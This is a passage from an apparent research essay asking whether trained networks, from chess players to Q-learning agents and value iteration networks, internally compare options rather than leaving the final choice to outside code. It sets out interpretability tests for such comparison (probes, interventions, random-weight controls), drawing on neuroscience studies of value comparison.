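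The player with sharpened probabilities rated 361 points higher, though both players used the same weights and one pass per move. A large difference in play can therefore come entirely from the rule for choosing moves from the network's outputs. No lead in the table is as large, though ratings from different pools of players are hard to compare. Miłosz and colleagues treat the sampled ratings as a measure of how concentrated a policy is rather than as a second measure of skill.

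### Single-pass play since 2024

The 2024 scores are no longer the best for play without search. Monroe and Chalmers' policy-only player, at 2347, was already rated above Ruoss and colleagues' largest action-value player, at 2299, and used about a thirtieth of the computation per move. Miłosz and colleagues started from a network they identify as the 2374-point policy in the table, and further training through self-play added at most about 17 points. Before that training, the network solved 58% of puzzles with a forced mate in exactly five moves, using one pass per move, with nothing outside the network examining later positions.

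Puzzle scores can be misleading as evidence of playing strength. When Miłosz and colleagues trained the same network directly on puzzle solutions as a control, its puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but its rating fell by 258 points. The puzzle percentages in Ruoss and colleagues' ablation are therefore weaker evidence about general play than the Elo columns.

Miłosz and colleagues also advise against the label "grandmaster", which several of these papers use. Ruoss and colleagues' largest network was rated 2895 in fast games against humans on Lichess but only 2299 against other programs. The only games on record against a human outside Lichess are five that Lin and colleagues report. Their network won all five, against a player rated a little over 2100.

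### A mate in three and a mate in five

In one of Ruoss and colleagues' games, their 9-million-parameter network played White against a human rated 2145. It could have forced mate in three moves with a knight check on h6, but it played a knight check on d6 that forced mate in five.

This happens because Stockfish reports a forced mate as a number of moves, without an ordinary score, and Ruoss and colleagues converted all such reports to a win percentage of 100. A mate in three and a mate in five therefore have the same target, the top bin. The outside rule compares two scores at the top of the scale, and if the network's predictions differ slightly, the difference need not favour the quicker mate.

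A slower mate still wins if the player follows it through, but this player has no memory of its earlier moves. On the next turn it scores every move afresh and may start on a different mate. Ruoss and colleagues report that it sometimes switched between mates like this in completely winning positions, and that the delay could keep it from winning.

They fixed this by changing the outside code. If the top five moves all scored above 99%, the code checked this with Stockfish and then played the one Stockfish ranked highest. They also added a rule for draws by repetition, which the network cannot account for because its input leaves out earlier positions. If a move would repeat a position for the third time, the code set that move's score to 50%. Humans on Lichess therefore played against the network combined with these rules, and in some won positions Stockfish chose among the network's top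 five moves.

We can't tell from this failure whether the network internally distinguishes the two mates. It might represent one as shorter and still give both the same score, because it was trained to score them equally.

### Comparisons that a single pass could still contain

Ruoss and colleagues' action-value and state-value players show that a system can choose strong moves when outside code does the entire final comparison. This result does not rule out comparison of later moves within a forward pass.

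Suppose a candidate move leaves White's queen open to capture. The move's value depends on whether Black can take the queen safely or would be checkmated after taking it, and on what else Black could play. A network might score the resulting position by recognising a familiar pattern. Or it might evaluate several of Black's replies internally and base its score on the best one for Black. Either way, it would output the same kind of number, and the outside code would use it in the same way.

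The second possibility is serious for Leela because Jenner and colleagues found look-ahead in its T82 network, though only along a single line of play. T82's ratings of 2292 and 2418 come from players without tree search, but this means only that the code around the network did not search, and the network itself may still have looked ahead.

Ruoss and colleagues offer only indirect evidence of search in their own networks. They point out that a transformer might carry out successive steps of a search in successive layers, in which case deeper networks could search further. With the number of parameters held roughly constant, networks of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 layers solved 54.7%, 40.5%, 79.5%, 81.3% and 79.5% of the puzzles. Depth helps up to a point, which is equally consistent with an internal search and with a network that builds more elaborate patterns from simpler ones.

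## Does training towards the best action put a comparison into the weights?

A network may need to make a comparison internally to produce the numbers it learns to output, even if outside code makes the final choice. The optimal state value, V*(s), is by definition the largest of the optimal action values, so a network that outputs V*(s) correctly for every state computes a function equal to that maximum.

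Q-learning, the method behind the deep Q-network, trains towards a maximum directly. It rests on the Bellman equation, which Mnih and colleagues write as

Q*(s,a) = E[r + γ maxₐ′ Q*(s′,a′)]

Here r is the reward for action a, s′ is the next state, and γ is the discount rate. The network receives only the current state, but an accurate output for a has to include the value of the best action one step later, which depends on the best action after that, and so on. This may suggest that a network that gets this right in one forward pass must evaluate several options in its layers and keep the best.

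### The maximum in the training code

Suppose an action earns r = 0, the discount rate is 0.9, and the network's outputs for the next state are (1, 3, 2). In Mnih and colleagues' algorithm, the training code takes the largest of the three and calculates the target:

y = 0 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.7

The code then adjusts the weights slightly to shrink (2.7 − Q(s,a))². If the network's output for the action is 2.5, the update raises it. The three next-state values affect this update only through the 2.7. Next-state values of (3, 3, 3) or (−5, 3, 0) would lead to the same update, and so would an action that ended the task with a reward of 2.7.

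The next-state values come from a separate forward pass, and the update treats the target as a constant. The update doesn't adjust the weights to make that pass better at finding a maximum, because the code finds it. If a programmer replaced the maximum with the mean, the target would be 1.8, and the network's design and the rest of the update could stay the same.

So using a maximum to compute the target doesn't mean that the network itself computes a maximum. This doesn't fully answer the objection, though, because over millions of updates the targets describe a function, and a network that fits this function closely enough may have to compute the maximum itself.

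Many state-value heads are never trained on a target that contains a maximum. In the actor-critic baseline in *TreeQN and ATreeC* (Farquhar, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2017), the value head learns from the rewards of the next few steps plus its own estimate for the state reached after them. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) trains its value head on the rewards that the agent went on to collect. These values approach V* as the policy improves because the policy takes the best action more often, while the value head still only has to predict the rewards that follow.

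In Q-learning, Q*(s,a) contains a maximum over the actions available in s′, the state the agent reaches after taking a. A network that computed this maximum internally would be comparing options for its next move, and the argmax outside the network would still compare the options for the current one.

### When a network has to compare

The objection is right about some networks. Take a task in which the agent sees two offers, x and y, and may accept one of them. The optimal value is max(x, y). Most networks are built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise, and one such unit is enough to compare two numbers. Myrisiotis (2026), in *A Hand-Checkable Proof That Two Hidden ReLU Layers Compute the Maximum*, gives the identity

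max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y)

The hidden unit measures how far x exceeds y. For the offers (0.7, 0.4) it reads 0.3, and the output is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. For (0.4, 0.7) it reads 0, and the output is 0.7 + 0 = 0.7. (A strictly layered network needs two more units to carry y to the output, since y = ReLU(y) − ReLU(−y).)

If training produced these weights, the network has learned a real comparison. In the earlier two-action example, a probe could recover the difference between two action values although nothing in the network computed it, but here a unit computes the difference and the output depends on it. A network with a single value output can therefore compare, but the output doesn't show that it does. The output is 0.7 in both cases, whichever offer is larger, and a network that worked in a completely different way could also output 0.7.

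A ReLU network that outputs the maximum exactly needs units of this kind. If y is fixed at 0.5 and x rises from 0 to 1, the maximum stays at 0.5 until x reaches 0.5, then equals x, so its graph has a kink at x = y. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) explains that a ReLU network is linear as long as none of its units switches on or off, so some unit must switch at the kink. The same holds for every other value of y, so units must switch all along the line x = y.

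In a network with one hidden layer, each unit switches along a single straight line. Finitely many such lines can cover the line x = y only if one of them is that line, and a unit that switches there computes a multiple of x − y. In deeper networks, the switching boundaries can bend and different units can switch along different parts of x = y, so the comparison may be harder to find.

The argument doesn't work in reverse, because a network can contain a switching unit without making a comparison. For example, ReLU(y) and ReLU(−y) both switch at y = 0, but ReLU(y) − ReLU(−y) = y, which has no kink. Safran (2026), in *A Depth Hierarchy for Computing the Maximum in ReLU Networks*, points out that an earlier proof overlooked cases in which the kinks of several units cancel. A researcher who finds a unit that switches where two options are equal still has to show that the switch affects the output.

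With more options, the network needs more units and its comparison can take unfamiliar forms. As Safran explains, the maximum of d numbers has a separate kink for each pair, where one overtakes the other to become the largest. Ten options have 45 such pairs. The obvious design is a knockout tournament, in which each layer keeps the larger number from each pair, and it needs three hidden layers for six options. Myrisiotis proves by hand that two hidden layers, with 17 and 41 units, are enough. His network arranges the six numbers around a hexagon and takes the larger number in each of 12 of the 15 pairs, leaving out the three pairs of opposite corners. The second layer combines these maxima into 39 differences, and a weighted sum gives the exact maximum of all six. Anyone who searched this network for a tournament, or for one first-layer unit per pair, could wrongly conclude that it doesn't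 compare all six numbers.

The number of units needed is not a serious obstacle, because real networks are far larger than Safran's lower bound requires. By that bound, a network with two hidden layers needs at least 104 units in its wider layer to find the exact maximum of 30 numbers, about as many as there are legal moves in a typical chess position.

Working out the values of the options may be the harder part. *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) constructs tasks in which any Q-function that leads to at least 92% of the best possible reward must have a number of linear pieces that grows exponentially with how far ahead the agent must look. This supports the objection, because it rules out a simple formula as a shortcut in those tasks. However, it also means that a network with a fixed number of layers and a reasonable width cannot act nearly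 optimally in them. A boundary between two linear pieces also need not be a place where one action's value overtakes another's.

### Coming close without comparing

The kink argument applies only to exact networks, and trained networks are rarely exact. Training reduces the average squared error, and a small or rare mistake adds little to that average. *How Many Neurons Does it Take to Approximate the Maximum?* (2023) notes that keeping the average error low is less demanding than keeping the worst error low.

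Some approximations still compare. The formula y + ReLU(x − y − 0.02) switches slightly to one side of x = y and is never wrong by more than 0.02. Others don't. If the two offers are independent random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, then

(x + y)/2 + 1/6

accounts for 75% of the variance in the larger offer. It has no kink, and no part of it depends on which offer is larger. If the offers never differ by more than 0.1, the average plus 0.025 is always within 0.025 of the maximum.

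Options with similar values are common in practice. In Wang and colleagues' Seaquest network, the best two actions were so close in value that an output giving the second-best action's value by mistake would typically be off by only about 0.3%. Training would do little to correct such a small error.

### A cue that makes comparison unnecessary

A network can even match the maximum throughout training without comparing anything. Suppose the screen's brightness always equals the larger of the two offers. A network that just copies the brightness then makes no errors, and neither does one that compares the offers. To tell them apart, we need inputs where the brightness differs from the larger offer. The table adds the averaging formula from above as a third candidate.

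| Input | Left offer | Right offer | Brightness | Comparing network | Brightness network | Averaging network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Training example | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Only the brightness changes | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| The smaller offer rises but stays smaller | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
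| The smaller offer overtakes the larger | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.97 |

The last three inputs all start from the first training example. Changing only the brightness shows that the brightness network isn't computing a maximum, but it doesn't show this for the averaging network. Raising the smaller offer a little does the reverse, because a true maximum doesn't change until the smaller offer exceeds the larger one.

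A subtler cue could be a lamp that always lights up on the side of the larger offer during training. Let c be 1 if the lamp is lit on the left and 0 if it is lit on the right. For left and right offers x and y between 0 and 1, a network that computes ReLU(x − 1 + c) + ReLU(y − c) outputs the offer on the lit side. This network selects an option and passes on its value, but the lamp determines which one. If the left offer is 0.7 and the right offer rises from 0.4 to 0.9 while the lamp stays on the left, the output stays at 0.7.

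Raileanu and Fergus describe a real case much like the brightness cue. In the video game Ninja, the agent earns 10 points for reaching a goal that is always to its right. They show two levels whose opening screens differ only in the background and wall colour. The agent finishes the level with a black background in 24 steps and the one with a blue background in 50. Because delay shrinks the reward, the black level's opening screen is worth more. An agent trained on 200 levels did give it the higher value, and since the two screens are otherwise equivalent, the estimates can only have differed because of the screens' appearance. Moving right is the best action in both, so comparing actions would not have helped the agent assign them different values.

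If a network passed tests like those in the table for every pair of offers, its output would have a kink along x = y, and in a ReLU network some units would have to switch there. Outputs can therefore provide evidence of comparison, but only through how they change across well-chosen inputs, so high accuracy on familiar inputs is not enough. The tests are much harder to run on a real game, where the input is a screen of pixels and nobody can raise the value of one action without changing anything else.

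### A maximum that never reaches the action

A network may compute a correct maximum and use it only to predict value. If the two-offer network has a policy head with logits 10x and 10y, softmax gives the left offer a probability of about 95% for the offers (0.7, 0.4). Deleting the hidden unit that computes ReLU(x − y) lowers the value output from 0.7 to 0.4 but doesn't change this probability, because the agent's choice doesn't depend on the comparison the network learned.

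In some agents the design guarantees this separation. Raileanu and Fergus use one network for the policy and another for state values. The value network helps calculate the policy's training targets, but deleting it after training would not change any action. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports, from tests on several actor-critic methods, that the policy and value parts come to capture different information once they no longer share layers.

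When the two heads share a trunk, the value head's features are at least available to the policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, says that the features useful for choosing actions and those useful for predicting returns are related but not identical. Training on values may still help build features the policy uses. Raileanu and Fergus cite earlier work in which completely separate networks learned far worse than a shared one, apparently because the policy's own training signal is sparse and noisy. To address this, they made the policy network also predict each action's advantage over the policy's usual behaviour. A comparison that first arose for the value head could therefore end up guiding actions, but testing whether it does would require intervening on the comparison itself.

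### Networks with the maximum written in

Some designers don't leave the maximum to training. Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Value Iteration Networks*, built a network around value iteration, a classic planning algorithm that applies the Bellman equation over and over until the values settle. For a map divided into squares, the network works as follows:

1. Several layers turn the map into a reward for each square.
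2. A convolution combines the rewards with the current values of neighbouring squares and produces several channels of action values for each square.
3. A fixed operation takes the largest channel at each square as that square's new value.
4. The network repeats steps 2 and 3, with the same weights, a set number of times (10 for an 8 by 8 map and 36 for a 28 by 28 map).
5. The action values at the agent's own square go to a final layer, which turns them into probabilities with softmax.

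Training sets the reward layers, the convolution weights and the weights of the final layer. The designers fixed the maximum, the number of repetitions and the rule that picks out the agent's square. If a square's channels hold 1, 3 and 2, the network passes on 3, as it would have before any training. In Q-learning, the training code takes the maximum. Here the forward pass takes it, but the comparison is still built in. Training contributes the evaluations. The input marks where the goal and the obstacles are but gives no rewards for them, and the learned reward map is positive at the goal and strongly negative at obstacles. The link between channels and moves is also learned, since the network has 10 channels and the agent has only 8 moves.

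Tamar and colleagues' results also show that accurate outputs can be weak evidence about the computation behind them. On 28 by 28 maps, an ordinary convolutional network predicted the wrong next move slightly less often than the value iteration network did (9% against 11%). But it reached the goal on only 76.6% of maps, compared with 97% for the value iteration network.

TreeQN, the network with a built-in tree search that Hubinger and colleagues mention, has a different fixed operation. It encodes the current state as a list of numbers, then predicts the reward and the next state for each action, and repeats this from every predicted state down to a set depth. It estimates the values of the states it reaches and passes these back up the tree to give one action value per current action. Training sets the encoder and the functions that predict states, rewards and values. Farquhar and colleagues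 fixed the shape of the tree and the formula that combines the values of several actions on the way back up:

b(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ softmax(x)ᵢ

This is an average weighted towards the larger values. For (1, 3, 2), the weights are about 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24, so the result is 2.58, between the mean of 2 and the maximum of 3. Farquhar and colleagues chose it because, with a true maximum, training would adjust only the best path through the tree.

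A TreeQN of depth one never uses this formula. It looks one step ahead along each current action and has no later actions to combine, so it has no built-in comparison. Yet this version accounts for most of TreeQN's gains on Atari. On Seaquest, an ordinary deep Q-network scored 3,465, while TreeQN scored 9,302 at depth one and 8,241 at depth two. In a box-pushing game, however, deeper trees learned faster and played better. When Farquhar and colleagues inspected the trees, they found that the agent often didn't take the actions on the highest-scoring branch, so a designer can build a comparison into a network and still not know what the compared values represent.

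Removing the built-in maximum doesn't always reduce performance. In *Gated Path Planning Networks*, Lee, Parisotto and colleagues (2018) replaced the maximum in value iteration networks with an LSTM, a general-purpose unit whose learned gates control what it keeps and overwrites. On 15 by 15 mazes with four compass moves, the best LSTM version predicted a shortest possible path 99.2% of the time, compared with 93.9% for the best value iteration network. When the agent could also move diagonally, the scores were 98.8% and 96.3%.

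This result favours the objection more than any other here, because the LSTM version finds shortest paths even though its design doesn't include a maximum over moves. Training may have built something in the gates that has the same function. But the gates could also spread information about distance through the maze in some other way, and the maze scores are compatible with both explanations.

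## What internal evidence would go beyond the built-in structure?

To find out whether the LSTM network compares moves in its gates, researchers would have to examine its internal activity with a clear idea of what would count. For an experimenter, the three conditions for learned comparison turn into five requirements:

1. Evaluations of at least two options, including options that the network rejects, are present before the output layer.
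2. The code for value holds when the options change place, label or number.
3. A later signal depends on the difference between those evaluations.
4. Changing one evaluation changes the choice as predicted, while raising all of them equally leaves the choice alone.
5. These results depend on trained weights and do not appear in untrained networks of the same design.

Some of these criteria are easy to meet by accident, so none is convincing alone. Much of the experience with them comes from neuroscience, where researchers have looked for value comparison in neural activity.

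### Two evaluations on a common scale

The network's internal evaluations must include one for a rejected option, because the value of the chosen option is hard to tell apart from a state value. They must also appear before the output layer, because a deep Q-network has one output per action by design, and finding one score per action in that layer is not evidence of learned comparison.

Even in the last layer of the trunk, separate scores for each action are weak evidence of learned comparison. Each output is a weighted sum of that layer's activity, so a linear probe can recover every action's score from it, whether the weights are trained or random. Separate evaluations are more informative if they appear in earlier layers, or if something other than the output layer takes them as input.

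Strait, Sleezer and Hayden (2015), in *Signatures of Value Comparison in Ventral Striatum Neurons*, recorded 124 neurons in a brain region involved in reward while two monkeys chose between gambles for water. The monkeys saw two offers, one after the other, and then chose. In the half-second after the second offer appeared, firing varied with that offer's value in 21.8% of the neurons and with the first offer's value in 12.9%. The region therefore carried both values at once, before the monkey reported its choice.

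The network's code for value must also stay the same when the options switch positions. A unit that tracks the value of whatever is on the left may simply feed the output for "go left", and 0.6 in that unit need not mean the same as 0.6 in the unit for the right. If the same pattern of activity represents a value of 0.6 wherever the offer appears, the network has put its options on a common scale, and a later stage can compare them directly.

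Some neurons behave this way. In *Absence of Spatial Tuning in the Orbitofrontal Cortex*, Grattan and Glimcher (2014) had two monkeys look towards 81 different locations to earn three kinds of juice. The value-related neurons they studied did not respond to the direction or size of the eye movement. The number of options can matter more. In the superior colliculus, a region that helps control eye movements, early activity for an option changed with the menu (*Transforming absolute value to categorical choice in primate superior colliculus*). Shortly before the reward, activity for an unchosen option of a given value was the same across menus. An experimenter who measured only the early activity would wrongly conclude that the region has no stable value code.

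The "same code" can change with an option's role and still be usable, as long as it changes in a regular way. Strait and colleagues found that neurons responded to the second offer much as they had responded to the first when it was on the screen (the correlation was 0.64). But by then, their response to the remembered first offer had changed, and in the example neuron it had reversed.

### A signal that depends on both options

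Comparison by mutual inhibition would produce the reversal. In this mechanism, two groups of neurons each represent one option and suppress each other until one wins. *Medial and orbital frontal cortex in decision making and flexible behavior*, a review, describes how models of this kind predict that total activity should reflect the value of the chosen option minus the value of the unchosen one.

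In Strait and colleagues' example neuron, firing rose with the value of the second offer (regression coefficient 0.17) and fell with the value of the first (−0.10), so it followed a weighted difference between the two. Across the recorded neurons, the coefficients for the two offers were also negatively correlated (−0.29). *Correlates of decisional dynamics in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex* reports a correlation of −0.30 in another region, and explains that opposed codes in effect subtract one value from the other, so the sign of the result gives the choice.

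A difference signal is ambiguous on its own. An agent's tendency to pick an option usually rises with that option's advantage over the alternative, so a signal that tracks this tendency looks like a difference in value even if the agent never evaluated either option. Recordings also can't show that any later stage uses the signal. Strait and colleagues came closer by showing that variation in firing that the offers did not explain still correlated with the choice, but this too is a correlation. In an artificial network, researchers can change the activity and see whether the choice changes.

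### Why a flipped choice is not enough

An intervention that flips a choice is not strong evidence of comparison. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish causal relevance, which means that changing a component changes the behaviour, from causal role, which is what the component does. The same effect can fit several accounts of the role, so they advise researchers to state the operation in advance and derive which later quantities should change and which should not.

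Suppose options A and B have internal values of 0.6 and 0.5, and the system chooses A. An experimenter then raises B's value by 0.2.

| What the system does | Effect on B or on the value output | Effect on A | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores with an outside argmax | B's output rises from 0.5 to 0.7 | A's output stays at 0.6 | Flips to B |
| Internal comparison | B's value code rises from 0.5 to 0.7 | A's value code stays at 0.6, but its later choice signal falls from 0.1 to −0.1 | Flips to B |
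| A policy that merely correlates with value | The probe's reading for B rises from 0.5 to 0.7 | None | Stays with A |
| A state-value signal only | The value output rises from 0.6 to 0.7 | None | Stays with A |

The table assumes that A's choice signal is A's value minus B's, and that the value output is the larger of the two values. A flip in the choice rules out a policy that merely correlates with value and a signal that affects only the state value. The flip could still come from either an internal comparison or an argmax outside the network. To tell these apart, the experimenter has to find a signal for A that falls even though A's own evaluation has not changed.

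A state-value signal can be useful without comparing options, as the value neurons described in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* show. The activity of this small set of neurons predicts state value, and the neurons are good predictors of the model's confidence. A second set tracks the error in the value prediction from step to step and can guide a search while the model is running. The paper also gives causal evidence that the value neurons encode information about reward. But a single prediction for the current state contains no score for a rejected option, and when a search uses such signals, the search procedure does the comparing.

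An experimenter can even flip a choice by editing a quantity that the network never computes. In the earlier example with two actions, the trunk's activity was (1, 2), the outputs were 0.7 for left and 0.8 for right, and a probe with weights (−0.3, 0.2) gave the difference of 0.1. Subtracting those weights from the activity gives (1.3, 1.8). The probe now gives −0.03, the outputs are 0.83 for left and 0.80 for right, and the agent goes left. The edit flipped the choice by raising the score for left and leaving the score for right unchanged, so the flip does not show that a difference signal controls the choice.

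Raising both values by 0.2, to 0.8 for A and 0.7 for B, checks the intervention itself. A's choice signal should still be 0.1, and the system should still choose A. If it switches to B, the edit has probably disturbed something else, or the two codes are not on the same scale. The check also works if the network compares ratios instead of differences. The ratio of A to B falls from 1.2 to about 1.14, which might make a probabilistic choice less certain, but A's value is still higher. An outside argmax would also pass, so passing is not evidence that the comparison is internal.

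Adding a number to a network's activity may also put the network in a state that never occurs naturally. An interchange intervention instead copies activity from the run on one input into the run on another. The experimenter would take B's value code from a situation in which B is worth 0.7 and insert it where B is worth 0.5. The simple model "take the option with the larger value" predicts a switch to B. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines interchange intervention accuracy as the proportion of such interventions in which the network and the simple model behave alike. A network with an outside argmax could score 100% if the test covers only final choices, so the simple model also has to include A's later choice signal.

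Interventions can also miss a comparison that exists. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice in which researchers silenced a movement-planning area on one side of the brain. Its activity recovered quickly afterwards, but not when the researchers silenced both sides. The two sides were partly redundant, and each could restore the other's activity. A network with two copies of a selection mechanism might likewise make the same choice after an experimenter disables one.

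### Measuring before softmax and centring

A formula that the designers wrote can also lower A's signal. If A's score stays at 0.6 while B's rises from 0.5 to 0.7, softmax lowers A's probability from 52.5% to 47.5%, and the centring step in a dueling network lowers A's centred advantage from 0.05 to −0.05.

Both results match the table's description of an internal comparison, so experimenters have to measure A's signal before either formula applies. That means measuring at the logits or earlier in a policy head, and in the advantage stream before the subtraction in a dueling network.

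Transformers complicate this because every layer contains fixed formulas. Layer normalisation rescales a list of activities together, so raising one can shrink the others. Attention, which lets one position in the input draw on information from others, uses softmax to divide its weight among them. Every point in the trunk comes after at least one of these formulas.

A mechanism that uses attention to select among options could still be learned. The softmax in attention is built in, but the design doesn't make it operate on the values of moves, so the network would have to learn to compute those values and feed them into the softmax. Similarly, a ReLU is a fixed formula, and in the two-offer network it became a comparison because training set its input to x − y. By contrast, the centring step in a dueling network operates on the actions' scores even before training.

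### Untrained networks as a control

Comparing a trained network with untrained copies shows how much of a result comes from the design. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this into a statistical test. Its title refers to a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to social emotions in a dead fish. The test applies the same analysis to the trained network and to B copies with random weights, and calculates

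p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 100 copies, the smallest possible p is 1/101, or about 0.01.

The paper applies this test to probes that use the activity of BERT, a language model, to predict whether a film review is positive. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. The words of a review contain a lot of information about its verdict, and some of that information survives a pass through random layers.

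In another experiment, probes predicted the coordinates of places from a language model's activity on their names. The model's input embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words before the first layer, already accounted for about 45% of the variance. To measure what the later layers add, the control kept those embeddings and randomised only the layers after them. The final layers of the trained model did significantly better than this control.

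A search for learned comparison could use both kinds of control. Randomising the whole network shows whether the design alone makes A's signal fall when B's value rises, as it would in a dueling network. Randomising only the layers thought to contain the selection stage tests whether the effect depends on what those layers learned in training. If the effect survives, it doesn't depend on that learning, but its disappearance would be weaker evidence that it does, because random weights would also destroy almost anything else those layers do.

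Interventions, like probes, need an untrained network as a control. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reports interchange intervention accuracies of over 80% in randomly initialised models. Every such test relies on an alignment map, which translates between the network's activity and the quantities in the simple model. The maps in these experiments could be non-linear, and a sufficiently flexible map can supply structure that the network lacks. Restricting the map to linear functions reduces this danger, but the test would then miss a comparison that the network encodes non-linearly.

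### Probes that do the comparing themselves

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe's own learning. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from a language model's activity. They also trained probes to predict random labels, after giving each word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 labels at random. The model can't have learned these random labels, so a probe can get them right only by memorising which label goes with which word. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between a probe's accuracy on parts of speech and its accuracy on random labels its selectivity.

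A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random labels, a selectivity of 26 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The larger probe's accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about what the model represents, because the probe does nearly as well on labels that have nothing to do with language.

A probe trained to predict which of two moves is better could have the same problem. A control for it might assign each pair of moves a fixed, random winner. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that such control tasks are unlike the real task. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but its random label never changes, so memorising is the best strategy. Random winners would have the same weakness, because which move is actually better depends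 on the position.

High selectivity would still not show that the network compares anything, because a probe can memorise nothing and still do the subtraction itself, as the linear probe in the two-action example does. To attribute the subtraction to the network, an experimenter has to find a later part of the network that depends on the result.

The probe may also have detected the wrong quantity. *Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) discusses probes that predicted "king safety" from AlphaZero's activity. King safety correlates strongly with the number of pieces on the board, so the probes may have detected that instead. Editing the activity does not fully solve the problem, because it is hard to change how a network represents king safety without changing much else that it represents about the position.

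### Action probabilities mistaken for action values

A signal can correlate closely with an action's value but represent only the tendency to choose that action. *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* (Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein, 2018) showed how easily this misleads researchers. In the experiments it criticises, an animal repeatedly chooses between two actions whose chances of reward change from time to time. The experimenters fit a Q-learning model to the animal's choices to estimate each action's value on every trial. They count a neuron as an action-value neuron if its firing correlates significantly with exactly one of the two estimates.

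Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein applied this method to simulated neurons whose function they knew. "Policy" neurons, which encoded only the probability of choosing an action, came from a simulated agent that adjusted this probability without computing action values. The firing rates of "random-walk" neurons drifted independently of the task.

| Simulated neurons | Share that the standard method classified as action-value neurons |
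|---|---|
| True action-value neurons | 42% |
| Random-walk neurons | 42% |
| Policy neurons | 38% |
| Expected by chance | about 9.5% |

The random-walk neurons passed because their firing and the estimated values both changed slowly, and two slowly changing quantities often correlate by chance. To correct for this, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein compared how each neuron's firing correlated with values from its own session and with values from other sessions. In recordings from 214 neurons in rats, 32% appeared to represent action values under the standard method, and 3.6% did under the corrected test. Someone who tests a chess network on successive positions from a few games could make the same mistake, because material and winning chances also change slowly during a game.

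The policy neurons passed for a different reason. The probability of choosing the first action depends on Q₁ − Q₂, so it correlates with both values, in opposite directions. The recordings are noisy, so often only one of the two correlations reaches significance. The neuron then looks as if it encodes only that action's value.

The remedy uses the sum of the two values. Their sum and difference have a covariance of

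Cov(Q₁ + Q₂, Q₁ − Q₂) = Var(Q₁) − Var(Q₂)

If an experimenter sets the rewards so that the two action values, Q₁ and Q₂, vary equally, their sum and difference are uncorrelated. A policy neuron's activity should then correlate with the difference but not the sum, while the activity of a neuron that encodes Q₁ should correlate with both. In simulations that also mixed the reward conditions at random from trial to trial, 32% of true action-value neurons passed the tests for both correlations, compared with 5% of policy neurons and 0.2% of random-walk neurons.

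An experimenter could run the same test on a network by comparing situations where two options are worth (0.6, 0.5) with situations where they are worth (0.9, 0.8). A signal for the policy should be about the same in both, while an evaluation of either option should rise by 0.3. The test matters particularly for policy heads, because almost any set of action probabilities can be written as the softmax of some set of action values.

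Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein did not claim that the striatum, the brain region in question, lacks action values. Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021) defend the idea that it has them in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*. *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* reports that stimulating dopamine neurons in mice is enough to create action-value signals in some striatal neurons. That paper also estimates the values with a Q-learning model, so its conclusion depends on how well it excludes the same two errors.

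### Are these demands too strict?

Someone might object that the five requirements describe a tidy algorithm that no trained network is likely to contain. *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, a forum post about networks that run their own internal optimization, instead expects "a messy stack of heuristics combined with search-like abilities". It compares such a network to a chess grandmaster who has one second to move. With no time to work through a tree of moves, the grandmaster relies on habits shaped by years of doing so. On this view, the amount of search a network does increases gradually, with no point at which search begins.

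Attempts to define search run into the same difficulty. *Searching for Searching for Search* starts from Abram Demski's distinction between selection, which evaluates several candidates and picks one, and control, which produces a single response by rule. A thermostat is the usual example of control, but one could also describe it as searching over two options, "up" and "down". The post reaches a definition of search that covers every case its author could think of, but calls it useless because it is too broad to guide an experiment. It suggests looking for smaller steps instead, such as evaluating, comparing or selecting.

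That proposal supports testing for comparison separately from search, but it also shows that the requirement for evaluations is too narrow. The post defines comparing as ranking options, without necessarily scoring each one or ranking them consistently. A network might prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of separate values could produce this pattern, so the network would fail the requirement even though it compares options in pairs.

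The network may also compare things other than moves. NicholasKees and janus point out that people often search over constraints, such as the threats that any good chess move has to answer. A network that weighed two threats and then found a move against the more serious one would be comparing, but a probe for move values might not detect it. They warn that experiments often test something much narrower than the hypothesis, so a negative result may only mean that the network uses a different format.

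The easiest requirement to drop is that the value code stay the same when the options are rearranged. *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* (Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues, 2020) reports that inactivating one brain area made mice choose erratically between juices. Neurons in that area encode the values of individual options by location, whereas the corresponding neurons in monkeys encode them by type of juice. An area can therefore be closely involved in choice even if its value code is tied to location. In a chess network, a code tied to squares would be unsurprising, because moves start and end on particular squares. The lack of a stable code is therefore not good evidence against comparison, although finding one would be good evidence of a common scale.

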